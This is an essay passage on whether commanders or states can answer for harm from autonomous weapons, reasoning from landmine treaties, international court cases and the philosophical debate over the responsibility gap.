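Governments that apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons usually propose that states ban the systems no commander could properly answer for and restrict the rest.

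Proposals for the first tier differ. Human Rights Watch (2021) set out the positions that states took that autumn. Ten states, among them Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted to ban both systems that target people and systems without enough predictability, reliability or oversight. Brazil, Chile and Mexico explicitly cited responsibility, proposing to ban, among other weapons, those too complex for a human to understand and those that made it impossible to attribute responsibility. On this approach, states would check for a responsibility gap before a weapon enters service and keep it out of service if they found one.

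The best-known version of the second tier is the ICRC's, from 2021. The ICRC recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons are used, for instance by confining them to places without civilians. It also recommended that humans supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

Each limit deals with a different thing the commander might not know. Information about traffic on the valley road goes out of date, so a short duration keeps the weapon active only for the period the commander has checked. A small area lets the commander check it properly. Limiting the types of target, for example to tanks, reduces the number of civilian objects that a sensor could mistake for a target. A limit on the number of engagements matters more for a classifier than for an old mine, because a program that mistakes one bus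 for a troop carrier may well make the same mistake with the next bus of that model. Requiring the weapon to stop after one strike until an operator has looked at the result might prevent the second mistaken strike, though not the first.

Supporters also want legal certainty. Austria, one of the leading supporters, told the expert group that states needed clear, binding rules on what was unacceptable and what they would accept "within agreed limits". The ICRC warned that without such rules some states would build and use weapons that others considered unlawful. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand said in a joint paper that ethics also required limits, since a weapon might be lawful and still be one that nobody ought to use.

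India, Russia and the United States replied that existing law was enough, and China took no clear position. India's stance is a little surprising, because in 1996 it wanted much tighter rules on remotely delivered mines than the conference would accept.

The ICRC's recommendations contain no figures like the 30 days or 72 hours in the mine protocol, with good reason, because an hour might be far too long in a city and very cautious in the middle of an ocean. But if the commander sets the figures, the second tier starts to resemble the standard already in the Pentagon's own directive, under which a weapon should finish its work within the time and area the commander intended. The remaining dispute is over whether the limits are binding law, and whether anyone else can say that a commander has set them too wide.

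### Do limits make the weapon respectable?

Campaigners made this objection to the 1996 protocol as soon as states adopted it. Ms Walker of Handicap International, speaking for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, said governments and armies had worked "long and hard" to keep some use of the weapon legal. According to the same United Nations record, the ICRC regretted that, for the first time in a humanitarian law treaty, states had permitted the continued use of an indiscriminate weapon and implicitly promoted new models of it. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI concluded that the text encouraged armies to make and use mines with timers. Mexico complained that the protocol just replaced cheap mines with expensive ones.

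American policy partly supports the critics. The Department of War cites Amended Protocol II's distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines in a policy that widens where American commanders may use mines. The protocol did not require this change, but the policy uses its terms.

Still, limits did stop some weapons. Pakistan told the closing session that it had frozen an entire programme of remotely delivered mines because they would not meet the new technical standard. Switzerland answered the critics that inadequate restrictions on everyone were better than none. Even where the critics are right about the political effect of limits, their objection does not show that a commander cannot answer for a weapon that stays within them.

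The two-tier proposal also incorporates part of the criticism. In 1996 states restricted anti-personnel mines but banned only undetectable ones. The ICRC called those restrictions "woefully inadequate". It now supports limits on autonomous weapons that attack objects, but only alongside a ban on those that attack people.

### Do armies keep to them?

Pakistan's delegate said in 1996 that indiscriminate mine use had been worst after the original Protocol II entered into force. Many non-parties ignored the rules, and some who were bound by them broke them. New Zealand concluded that states could not be relied on to police themselves, and Belgium warned that without verification they could escape the new obligations whenever they wished. Earlier in the conference, according to a UN record, a speaker cited an ICRC study on how hard it was to use anti-personnel mines according to legal and doctrinal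 norms at all. *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996), published in the ICRC's journal, said the revised rules were unlikely to reduce casualties significantly.

The objection is much stronger against some limits than others. A fence, a warning or a map depends on soldiers doing extra work, often under fire, for people they will never meet. A timer needs no one's cooperation once the mine is armed. The army still has to buy mines with timers, but an outsider can check this by examining the stockpile or a dud, which is easier than finding out whether sentries stood by a road three years ago.

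Designers could also build limits on place and on the number of strikes into an autonomous weapon, which they cannot do for a pressure plate. If a munition tracks its position, its software can prevent it from firing outside a set area. But software is easier to alter than a mine's battery, and a commander who is losing a battle may be tempted to extend the area or the hours. If the system logs the change, the log will at least show who made it. This is an advantage over the fence, but only if the army keeps the log and lets somebody see it.

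### The valley road

In version (a), only the commander's order sets the 72-hour limit. The mines have no timer, so the commander has authorised something open-ended, and on this view that is wrong even before any vehicle arrives. The destruction of the bus on day two still falls within the time and place the commander chose, and the commander must answer for it. If a leftover mine kills a farmer in year five, the commander is answerable for having left it there, but nobody judged that attack.

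The mines in version (b) stay within the 72 hours and roughly within the 4 kilometres. Their fuzes barely limit the targets, but the commander could compensate by closing the road at both ends, since most heavy vehicles that got through would then be military. A commander who left the road open authorised an attack on any heavy vehicle that came along, including the bus.

Version (c) has the best limits on paper. The order covered only armoured vehicles, but the classifier mistook the bus for one. A limit on targets works only as well as the sensor and program that apply it, so whether the commander can answer for the attack on the bus depends on what the tests had shown about such mistakes and whether the commander had read the results.

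A barrier with soldiers to turn traffic back would probably have saved the passengers in all three versions. Amended Protocol II requires a guarded barrier for long-lived anti-personnel mines, but for anti-vehicle mines it leaves the commander to judge what is feasible.

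## The view that no authoriser can answer for a weapon set off by a person

Fences, timers and maps make a civilian less likely to step on a mine, but they make no difference once somebody has stepped on one. The ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), a guide to the Mine Ban Convention, gives the example of a mine that maims a child playing football as readily as a soldier on patrol.

On the view behind the ban, an order given in advance cannot replace a decision about the person who sets off the mine. Whether a soldier may lawfully attack someone depends on facts about that person at that moment, such as whether they are fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. A commander who has mines laid in March cannot know these facts about whoever walks there in June, and the mine cannot check them. The commander can answer for laying the mine, but nobody can answer for a decision to attack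 the person who steps on it, because nobody makes that decision.

Campaigners in the 1990s talked more about amputations and lost farmland than about responsibility. But worry about mines left behind after a war does not fully explain why the convention also covers mines with timers that disable them. An objection to any mine that a person sets off explains it easily.

### What the 1997 definition covers

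Under Amended Protocol II, a mine counts as anti-personnel if it is "primarily designed" to explode when a person is present, comes close or touches it. The ICRC disliked the word "primarily" because a government could claim that a mine set off by a footstep had another main purpose. Other governments read the word more narrowly. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Austria declared in 1998 that the word served only to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when somebody tries to lift it or tamper with it.

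Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, trace how the word "primarily" was dropped from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Both were in the ICRC delegation at the Oslo conference that negotiated the convention. Austria wrote the first draft in late 1996 and kept the old definition. In Vienna the following February, representatives of 111 governments were about evenly divided over it. Austria's second draft, in March 1997, removed "primarily" and instead added an explicit exception for anti-handling devices. Sweden and the United Kingdom worried about having different definitions in two treaties, but the change was kept. The convention covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill.

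Command-detonated devices fall outside this wording because an operator chooses to set them off. A soldier bound by the convention may therefore fire a Claymore with a hand switch but may not fit it with a tripwire. The steel balls do the same damage either way, so if the drafters had objected only to the injuries, they would have had no reason to treat the two differently.

Anti-vehicle mines also fall outside the ban, and the negotiators had to decide how to treat those that a person could set off by accident. Stephen Goose, deputy head of the campaigners' delegation, recorded the discussion in Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*. The United Kingdom wanted the permitted anti-handling devices to include those that react when someone tampers with the mine "or otherwise disturb[s]" it. Norway proposed inserting "intentionally", so that an anti-vehicle mine that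 exploded when someone innocently brushed against it would count as an anti-personnel mine. The British delegation agreed the next day. Australia later asked the full conference to recognise a consensus that anti-vehicle mines functioning as anti-personnel mines were illegal, and nobody objected.

Norway's word partly explains the exception. Someone who deliberately lifts an anti-tank mine is quite likely to be an enemy engineer, whereas anyone might brush against one. But the inference is unreliable, because deminers and curious children also pick up mines. Governments have never fully agreed on which mines the ban covers. Some read it as covering any mine a person can set off, while others include only mines designed to be set off by a person. Goose's colleagues listed French, Swedish and Czech mines with tilt rods, thin poles that fire the mine when something pushes them over, and argued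 that the convention prohibits any use of these mines.

### The exceptions that states refused

Several governments went to Oslo hoping for exceptions. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines packed in the same canister as anti-tank mines. A country that Maslen and Herby do not name wanted to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", in line with the laws of war. The other delegations firmly rejected this because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. They could outvote the objectors because the conference rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if consensus failed.

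The proposal most relevant to autonomous weapons came from Australia, which wanted to exempt mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants. The conference rejected this, at least in part because nobody believed that such a mine existed or was under development. That was a good reason in 1997, but supporters of the ban would need another if a sensor could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians.

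The convention also does not condemn commanders who laid mines before it took effect in 1999. Austria's first draft prohibited anti-personnel mines because states deemed them "excessively injurious" and indiscriminate. Some governments objected that this implied they had been breaking the law for years, so in the final text each party only promises "never under any circumstances" to use them.

The promise made responsibility simpler for later commanders. An officer from a member state who orders soldiers to lay anti-personnel mines violates the ban by giving the order, even if nobody ever steps on one. An investigator does not have to work out what the officer expected or how many civilians used the path. Although supporters of the ban deny that anyone can properly answer for a death caused by a mine, their treaty makes it much easier to hold an officer accountable for ordering mines to be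 laid.

### The 1996 study of 26 conflicts

Governments that wanted to keep their mines argued that armies needed them and could use them carefully. The ICRC, which had supported a ban since February 1994, commissioned a study of both claims. Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a former British combat engineer who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, wrote most of the study, *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), which covers 26 conflicts. The military historian Geoffrey Best searched major military libraries for published accounts of mine use since 1940, and Blagden's team consulted officials from a dozen countries. Eight serving and retired officers, each from a different country, then met in Geneva and unanimously agreed on the conclusions, speaking for themselves rather than their governments.

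They found few cases in which an army had used anti-personnel mines in line with the law or its own doctrine. India and Pakistan came closest. In their wars, disciplined troops mapped the minefields, exchanged the maps afterwards and cleared the land quickly, and civilian casualties were reportedly negligible. But those wars were short and fairly static, and much of the mined land was farmland that both countries wanted back.

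Even professional armies had trouble with minefields elsewhere. In Korea, Australian troops suffered five casualties when they walked into a minefield that their Canadian allies had neither marked nor recorded. In Rhodesia, guerrillas dug their way through a 359-kilometre minefield with shovels. Frustrated police reservists added booby traps, and each army engineer squadron developed such unusual methods that other squadrons could not safely enter its minefields. A commander who authorised one of those minefields would have struggled to say what was in it.

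The officers also doubted that anti-personnel mines were worth having. They acknowledged the value of anti-tank mines, but found no war in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. They expected armies to scatter mines with self-destruct timers in huge quantities, with almost no way of marking them, and thought civilian casualties would almost certainly rise as a result.

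The study has weaknesses. The ICRC had already taken a position on a ban and had no access to classified records. Blagden also found that historians had barely recorded what anti-personnel mines achieved in battle, so the lack of evidence that they worked may partly reflect a lack of records. At an ICRC symposium in 1994, national military experts had unanimously called these mines a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. But according to the ICRC, ten officers from eight countries, including Ukraine and the United States, reviewed the study in Nairobi in 2004 and reaffirmed it.

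The study is strong evidence against relying on limits. It shows that armies rarely followed the rules that were supposed to make mines acceptable, and that enemy fire, bad weather and haste made those rules harder to follow. It does not show that a commander who followed them would be unable to answer for the result. If anything, the Indian and Pakistani minefields suggest that such a commander could.

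In one of the study's alternatives, a soldier decides whether the weapon fires, instead of the victim setting it off by stepping on it. On part of its border, South Africa used harmless sensors connected to Claymore-type munitions mounted on posts six metres high. When a sensor detected someone, a soldier in an armoured control post had to confirm before anything fired. The soldier could also switch the system off to let farmers and cattle through. This account comes from Vernon Joynt, a South African military and mine-clearance consultant, who claimed that the system had caused no accidental killings. The American Spider munition later gave an operator a similar role. Supporters of the ban do not object to such systems on grounds of responsibility, because somebody decides on each attack when it happens.

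### From footsteps to target profiles

Richard Moyes of Article 36 helped extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons in a 2019 discussion paper, *Target Profiles*. Designers use a target profile as a stand-in for "tank" or "soldier", but it may also fit things the commander never had in mind. On this view, a pressure plate and an AI classifier both use target profiles, though of very different complexity, so lawmakers can ask which profiles to allow. Article 36 wants to rule out profiles that represent people. It thinks reducing people to sensor data in order to kill them is dehumanising, and better sensors would not answer that objection.

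In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a similar ban in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asked states to add a paragraph, numbered 35 bis, to their draft set of elements, which contained no such prohibition. The new paragraph's central phrase comes from the law on mines.

| | Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Proposed paragraph 35 bis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Mines placed under, on or near the ground | Lethal autonomous weapons |
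| Trigger | "presence, proximity or contact of a person" | The same, for "one or more persons", or a target profile that "otherwise represents" people |
| Test | How the mine is designed | How the weapon is designed or used |
| Banned activities | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use | Development and use |

The reference to target profiles covers a case that did not arise with mines, because a drone may fly several kilometres to reach a person who has gone nowhere near it. The words "or used" extend the paragraph to the authoriser. If a commander set a munition built to attack vehicles to attack infantry instead, the manufacturer would have complied with the paragraph but the commander would not.

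The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Attacking soldiers who surrender may violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

This supplies the missing answer to Australia's 1997 proposal. Even a weapon that never mistook a farmer for a soldier would have to recognise when a soldier was no longer a lawful target. A uniform looks the same after its wearer surrenders, and a badly wounded soldier may be unable to signal. A future classifier might learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag, so the argument depends partly on technology. But the weapon would have to do far more than Australia's exemption required.

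The ICRC also worries about police use of the weapons. A machine that fires on anyone matching a profile would probably violate human rights law, which lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC also warns that armed groups, criminals or terrorists could acquire or modify the weapons. That danger is serious, but it also exists with rifles and has little bearing on whether a commander can answer for an attack.

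In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) addresses responsibility more directly, warning that users of autonomous weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". The same is true of soldiers who lay mines, except that a mine stays roughly where they put it. The ICRC has also observed that militaries are loosening their limits on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons.

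Campaigners also want a ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch urged the expert group to add one, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. It also asked the group to prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group in March, the coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

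These two prohibitions cover different attacks. A ban on targeting people protects a surrendering soldier on foot but still lets an uncontrolled weapon attack trucks. A ban on weapons without human control would also protect the trucks, but it might permit a weapon aimed at people if an operator approved each shot. If the concern is that nobody can answer for the attack, the second ban follows more directly.

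### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have made the argument in a more general form. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn rather than weapons in particular. Matthias reasons that we normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator knows how it behaves and can control it. But a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there is no one else to blame.

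Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His example is an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow considers who might be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limitations, and they cannot predict everything it will do. The commander gave the orders, but the more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less those orders determine whom it attacks. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He concludes that it is unethical to use the weapon if nobody can be.

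The argument needs adjusting to fit mines, because a pressure plate predictably fires whenever enough weight presses on it. The commander does not know who will come along, but knows what the mine will do to them. Matthias and Sparrow worry instead about machines that are themselves unpredictable. If an AI munition were left on a road to target people, the commander would know neither who would come along nor what the munition would do, so the mine precedent supports only part of the case against it.

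Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that Sparrow asks the wrong question. Since every engineered product sometimes fails, they argue, regulators should decide how often a weapon may fail, and its makers should have to meet that standard. If a weapon that meets the standard still kills someone wrongly, there may be nobody to blame, but this does not make it wrong to have used the weapon. Simpson and Müller judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, and they think that some autonomous weapons will. Anti-personnel mines look bad by this test, because they protect soldiers at the expense of whoever farms the land afterwards.

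In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects a different step, the claim that commanders lack control over the harm. A commander can control whether something happens without choosing how, and the surrendering soldiers would have lived if this commander had not deployed the weapon. This seems right. But commanders also have this kind of control over accidents they had no reason to expect, so it cannot establish blame by itself.

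Others trace the blame more directly to people. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that the machine makes no real decisions and only carries out those of the people who designed and deployed it, which is close to Wood's position. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke divides responsibility among the people in the chain of command who set the limits within which the weapon acts.

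The critics are persuasive about the decision to deploy. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot recognise surrender against troops who may well surrender has acted recklessly, and it would be odd to say that nobody is responsible. Supporters of a ban can accept this, because they also think the commander should never have given the order. But the critics do not identify anyone who considered whether to kill those particular soldiers, and the two sides disagree about whether a just attack needs such a person.

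Artillery makes it difficult to insist that answering for an attack always requires considering each person attacked. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and one of them may be about to surrender, but few people would ban artillery for that reason. Defenders of the ban can reply that the gunner, or an observer, knows that enemy soldiers are in the trench now and can stop firing when a white flag goes up. Nobody can do that for a mine, or for a munition that has lost contact with its operator. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that keep attacking people after everyone has stopped watching, and weaker against a weapon that an operator follows and can call off.

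### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Opponents of the ban can object that the Mine Ban Convention held for a quarter of a century, but several members left when they began to fear an invasion. By November 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or lie close to it, had withdrawn. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and growing military threats from Russia, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025).

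Ukraine, already at war, announced on 21 July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations until the war ended. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but under Article 20 of the convention, a state that is in an armed conflict at that point stays bound until the conflict ends, so Ukraine could not leave during the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, because the prohibitions also apply in wartime, and reports that several states lodged objections with the United Nations. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The campaign's annual survey, Landmine Monitor, found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines too.

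The remaining members met in Geneva in December 2025. In their final report, Abramson writes, they expressed "regret" at the withdrawals and affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine did not attend. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text did not reflect how serious the withdrawals were. In June 2026 the United Nations Inter-Agency Coordination Group on Mine Action urged the states that had left to rejoin, in its *Statement under agenda item 2. Universalization* (2026). Privitelli (2026), who directs the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, was also concerned in *Opening remarks by Ambassador Tobias Privitelli* about recent announcements that anti-personnel mines might go into production in Europe.

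The treaty's membership fell from 166 in 2025 to 162 as states left, but Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) presents this as proof that a state under threat can still accept the ban.

Whether the five gained much militarily is a separate question. The ICRC still argues that mines are ineffective and points to 1991, when Iraq laid nearly nine million and attackers breached the minefields within hours. But the ICRC's own 1996 study notes that coalition forces could go around most of the mined areas, which weakens the example. The study also questioned Finland's claim that anti-personnel mines were essential to its defence, because an attack from the east would come mainly in armoured vehicles. By 2024, according to the American defence secretary, Russian forces in Ukraine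 were leading their attacks with infantry on foot. This removes one reason for thinking that Finland had no use for the mines, though it does not prove that they work.

The latest casualty figures are weak evidence about the effect of the withdrawals. Mines and unexploded ordnance caused 6,929 known casualties in 2025, including at least 1,955 deaths and 4,930 injuries, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). ABC News reports that about 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians. Just over half were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which belongs to the convention. The number in Syria rose by more than 50 per cent as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. The first three European withdrawals took effect only in the last days of the year, so they cannot explain the increase. Human Rights Watch does blame part of the toll on new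 use, production and acquisition of mines. The figures also include anti-vehicle mines and other munitions that the ban does not cover.

The reasons governments gave for leaving matter more to the question of responsibility than how many left. They said that they needed the mines, but they did not claim to have found a mine that recognises civilians, or explain how a commander could answer for each person who steps on one. A weapon may be useful, even necessary, and still kill people whom nobody decided to attack, so if the argument for the ban was sound in 1997, Russia's behaviour has not refuted it.

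The withdrawals do show a practical weakness in the ban. In Oslo, states refused to allow an exception for emergencies because they expected it to destroy the treaty, but a state that feels threatened and is still at peace can exempt itself by giving six months' notice of withdrawal. The five states that withdrew remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so their commanders now answer for mines under its rules on fences, records and timers, which the ban was supposed to replace.

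### The valley road

None of the three weapons on the valley road violates the Mine Ban Convention. The buried and scatterable mines react to vehicles, and the ban does not cover them as long as a person cannot set them off by accident. The AI munitions are not mines, and the proposed paragraph 35 bis would not cover them either, since their target profile represents armoured vehicles.

The ICRC also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, but this limit would not have saved the passengers. The ICRC defends it with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. A commander who listed such buses as targets would break the proposed rule. The commander in the valley would have complied with it, having listed only armoured vehicles, but the weapon still hit a bus.

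The reasoning behind the ban on anti-personnel mines also applies to anti-vehicle mines. When a bus sets one off, nobody has considered whether to attack it, and a pressure fuze can no more distinguish a bus from a troop carrier than a child from a soldier. According to the ICRC's guide, anti-vehicle mines are less dangerous because they need a heavy load to set them off, armies use fewer of them, and they are easier to find. Those are sensible reasons for dealing with anti-personnel mines first, but they do not make anyone more able to answer for what happens to the people on the bus.

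Someone who holds this view consistently would therefore have to reject all three versions, unless an operator confirmed each strike. Someone who accepts anti-vehicle mines needs a further reason for treating people in vehicles differently from people on foot. The exclusion also leaves the bus under the ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the commander had ordered the AI munitions to attack soldiers walking along the road, paragraph 35 bis would have made the order itself a violation, before any of them fired.

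## The view that the state should answer for the harm, whoever was at fault

Those who want the state to answer for autonomous weapons start with the harm and leave the commander's guilt for later. Whether or not the commander did anything wrong, the bus passengers' families have lost people they depended on, and somebody has to dig up the mines still in the road. Supporters of this view can point out that the most concrete duties in mine law already work this way. A state has to clear mines because they are in the ground, even if nobody has proved that a soldier laid them badly.

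In its modest form, the view holds that a state that has broken the law owes reparation even if nobody can say which officer was to blame, and international courts already accept this. In its ambitious form, it holds that a state owes money for harm its weapon caused even if the state broke no law. Existing law requires very little of that kind, apart from clearing up after a war.

### Who has to clear the ground

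Article 3 of the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) makes each party to a conflict "responsible for all mines, booby-traps, and other devices employed by it", with no exception for mines that soldiers laid carefully. But this responsibility is to clear, remove, destroy or maintain the mines, and it gives an injured farmer no right to compensation.

Under Article 10, clearance must start without delay once active hostilities end, so nobody has to clear the valley road on day four if the war is still going on. Most of the work falls to whoever controls the ground by then. If the commander's army has lost the valley, the enemy must clear mines it did not lay. The army that laid them must provide technical and material assistance, as far as the party in control permits. It must also hand over its minefield records, although either side may withhold its records for security reasons while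 one side's troops are on the other's territory.

The Mine Ban Convention ties the duty even more closely to territory. Article 5 gives each member ten years from the date the treaty binds it to clear every anti-personnel mine in areas under its jurisdiction or control, no matter who laid it. A member that cannot finish in time may ask for extensions. Ukraine therefore has to clear the anti-personnel mines that Russia laid on its land, while Russia, which never joined, owes nothing under the convention. Article 6 spreads some of the cost by requiring every member "in a position to do so" to help with clearance and with victims' care, rehabilitation, and social and economic reintegration. This duty depends on what a member can afford, which each government largely judges for itself.

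Protocol V to the CCW, which states adopted in 2003, covers explosive remnants of war, meaning shells, bombs and other munitions that failed to explode or that an army abandoned. It excludes mines. Again, whoever controls the territory has to clear it, but the user has more duties than under the mine treaties. An army whose munitions lie on ground it no longer controls must help "where feasible", with money, equipment and people. It must also record what it fired and where, as far as practicable. The AI munitions in version (c) are not mines, so one that landed beside the road without exploding would come under Protocol V.

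| Treaty | Who clears | What the user owes after losing the area | Help for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | Whoever controls the area | Technical and material assistance, if the party in control permits it | No duty |
| Mine Ban Convention | The state with jurisdiction or control | No special duty | From every member in a position to help |
| Protocol V | Whoever controls the territory | Technical, financial, material or human assistance, where feasible | From every party in a position to help |

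These treaties show that states can have duties concerning a weapon regardless of who was to blame. They give much weaker support to the idea that the user should pay, because the affected state does most of the work and may pay most of the cost.

### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

In the best-known ruling on mines and state responsibility, the judges could not identify who had laid the minefield. On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through the strait between Corfu and Albania, along a channel the Royal Navy had swept two years earlier. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), 45 officers and sailors died and 42 were wounded. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel,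 in Albanian waters.

Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had colluded with Yugoslavia in laying them, or had at least known about them. The International Court of Justice (1949) set aside the first claim, for which Britain offered no evidence, and found the evidence of collusion too weak for such a serious charge.

The remaining question was whether Albania knew about the mines. The judges held that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens in its waters, so Albania's control over the strait did not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But this control made it hard for Britain to obtain direct evidence, so the judges allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that this evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

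Strong circumstantial evidence led the Court to conclude that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and one of its shore batteries had fired towards British cruisers in May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the coast, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. To test what a lookout could have noticed, the experts sent out a small motor ship with its lights off on a moonless night in January 1949, and observers on shore clearly saw and heard it. Albania had also protested about the British minesweepers but never about the mines.

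Albania should therefore have notified shipping and warned the squadron. Its lookouts reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the ships. The Court based these duties partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", since the Hague rules on sea mines applied only in wartime. By 11 votes to 5, it held that Albania was responsible for the deaths and damage and had to pay compensation.

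The Court never had to name an official who knew about the mines, so the case is good support for the modest form of the view. It is poor support for the ambitious form, because Albania was at fault for keeping quiet about a danger it knew of. Britain would probably have lost if thick fog had hidden the minelayers from Albania.

### Mines left behind in Ethiopia

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission shows how badly mine victims can fare when a state owes compensation only if it was at fault. After their war of 1998 to 2000, the two countries agreed to let the Commission decide what each owed the other for violations of international law. None of the mine treaties had been in force between them, so the Commission applied customary law in its *Partial Award, Central Front, Ethiopia's Claim 2* (2004). It found that customary law included the 1980 Protocol's rules on recording minefields and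 against indiscriminate use.

Ethiopia brought a claim over mines that Eritrean forces had left behind when they withdrew. The Commission accepted that these "blind weapons" had kept killing civilians who returned to their villages, but it did not find Eritrea liable. The evidence suggested that Eritrea had laid the mines in front of its fixed positions, which was a common and lawful defensive use. Eritrea should have taken reasonable precautions to protect civilians while its troops were there, such as putting up fences or signs, but the Commission had no evidence on whether it had. The Commission also did not fault Eritrea for leaving the mines in place, because an army driven out by an offensive may be unable to clear its minefields and may be relying on them to slow its pursuers.

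The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award, Western and Eastern Fronts, Ethiopia's Claims 1 & 3* (2005) attributes by far the most civilian casualties on the Western Front to shelling and landmines. Ethiopia submitted 197 sworn statements from civilians for that front, but its mine claims failed because both armies had used mines widely there and there was little or no evidence of who had laid which ones, or how. In the same award, the Commission held Eritrea liable for looting, because villagers had seen soldiers taking property and livestock. Mine-laying is less likely to have such witnesses, since a mine usually kills after the people who laid it have gone.

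According to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Final Award, Ethiopia's Damages Claims* (2009), Ethiopia also sought compensation for landmine deaths and injuries as a consequence of Eritrea's unlawful resort to force, a breach the Commission had already found. On this reasoning, a state that starts a war illegally may owe compensation for the harm its mines cause, even if its soldiers laid every one of them lawfully.

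The process was slow and indirect. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission* page dates the final awards to August 2009, nine years after the fighting. The claims belonged to the governments, not to the people the mines had injured, so the Commission had to ask both sides how they would get the money to civilian victims. It also acknowledged that its awards were probably much lower than what each side thought it was due.

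### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, wants to spare victims this burden of proof when the weapon is autonomous. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) proposes an equivalent for armed conflict, which would make a state responsible for its serious violations of IHL whether or not any individual has committed a crime. War crimes generally require someone to have acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof expects that an autonomous weapon will eventually sink a cruise ship or destroy a village even though no one acted in either way.

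Liability for these weapons would be strict, so a claimant would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Crootof argues that proving this would be nearly impossible with a system so complex and unpredictable. Using them is also "ultra-hazardous", meaning that a serious risk remains even if everyone takes the utmost care. Many legal systems treat keeping a dangerous animal similarly.

The choice of standard also affects how often a state uses autonomous weapons. If states paid only for negligence, a careful state would owe nothing however many it deployed. Under strict liability, any deployment could leave it owing compensation, so it has a reason to use the weapons less often as well as more carefully, and to protect them against hackers. It could still defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

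Crootof would ideally like a treaty to set up a special tribunal. Independent representatives could bring claims there for victims, whose own governments may have political reasons not to sue.

The 2016 proposal defines a war tort as a violation of IHL, but a mistaken strike on a bus may not violate IHL, and the families could then receive nothing. Crootof left open whether states should pay for all unanticipated harm to civilians. A later article with the same title, *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), proposes an international regime under which states would also pay for lawful, unintended harm, for which nobody is currently liable.

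Crootof also distinguishes autonomous weapons from landmines, which only react to a preset trigger, and suggests that negligence may be a better standard for weapons that are not autonomous. That suggestion is hard to defend in the valley road case. Like an autonomous weapon, a buried mine poses a risk to civilians that care cannot remove, and Ethiopia's claims show how hard it is to prove that anyone laid mines carelessly. Both of Crootof's reasons for strict liability therefore apply to versions (a) and (b) at least as well as to version (c).

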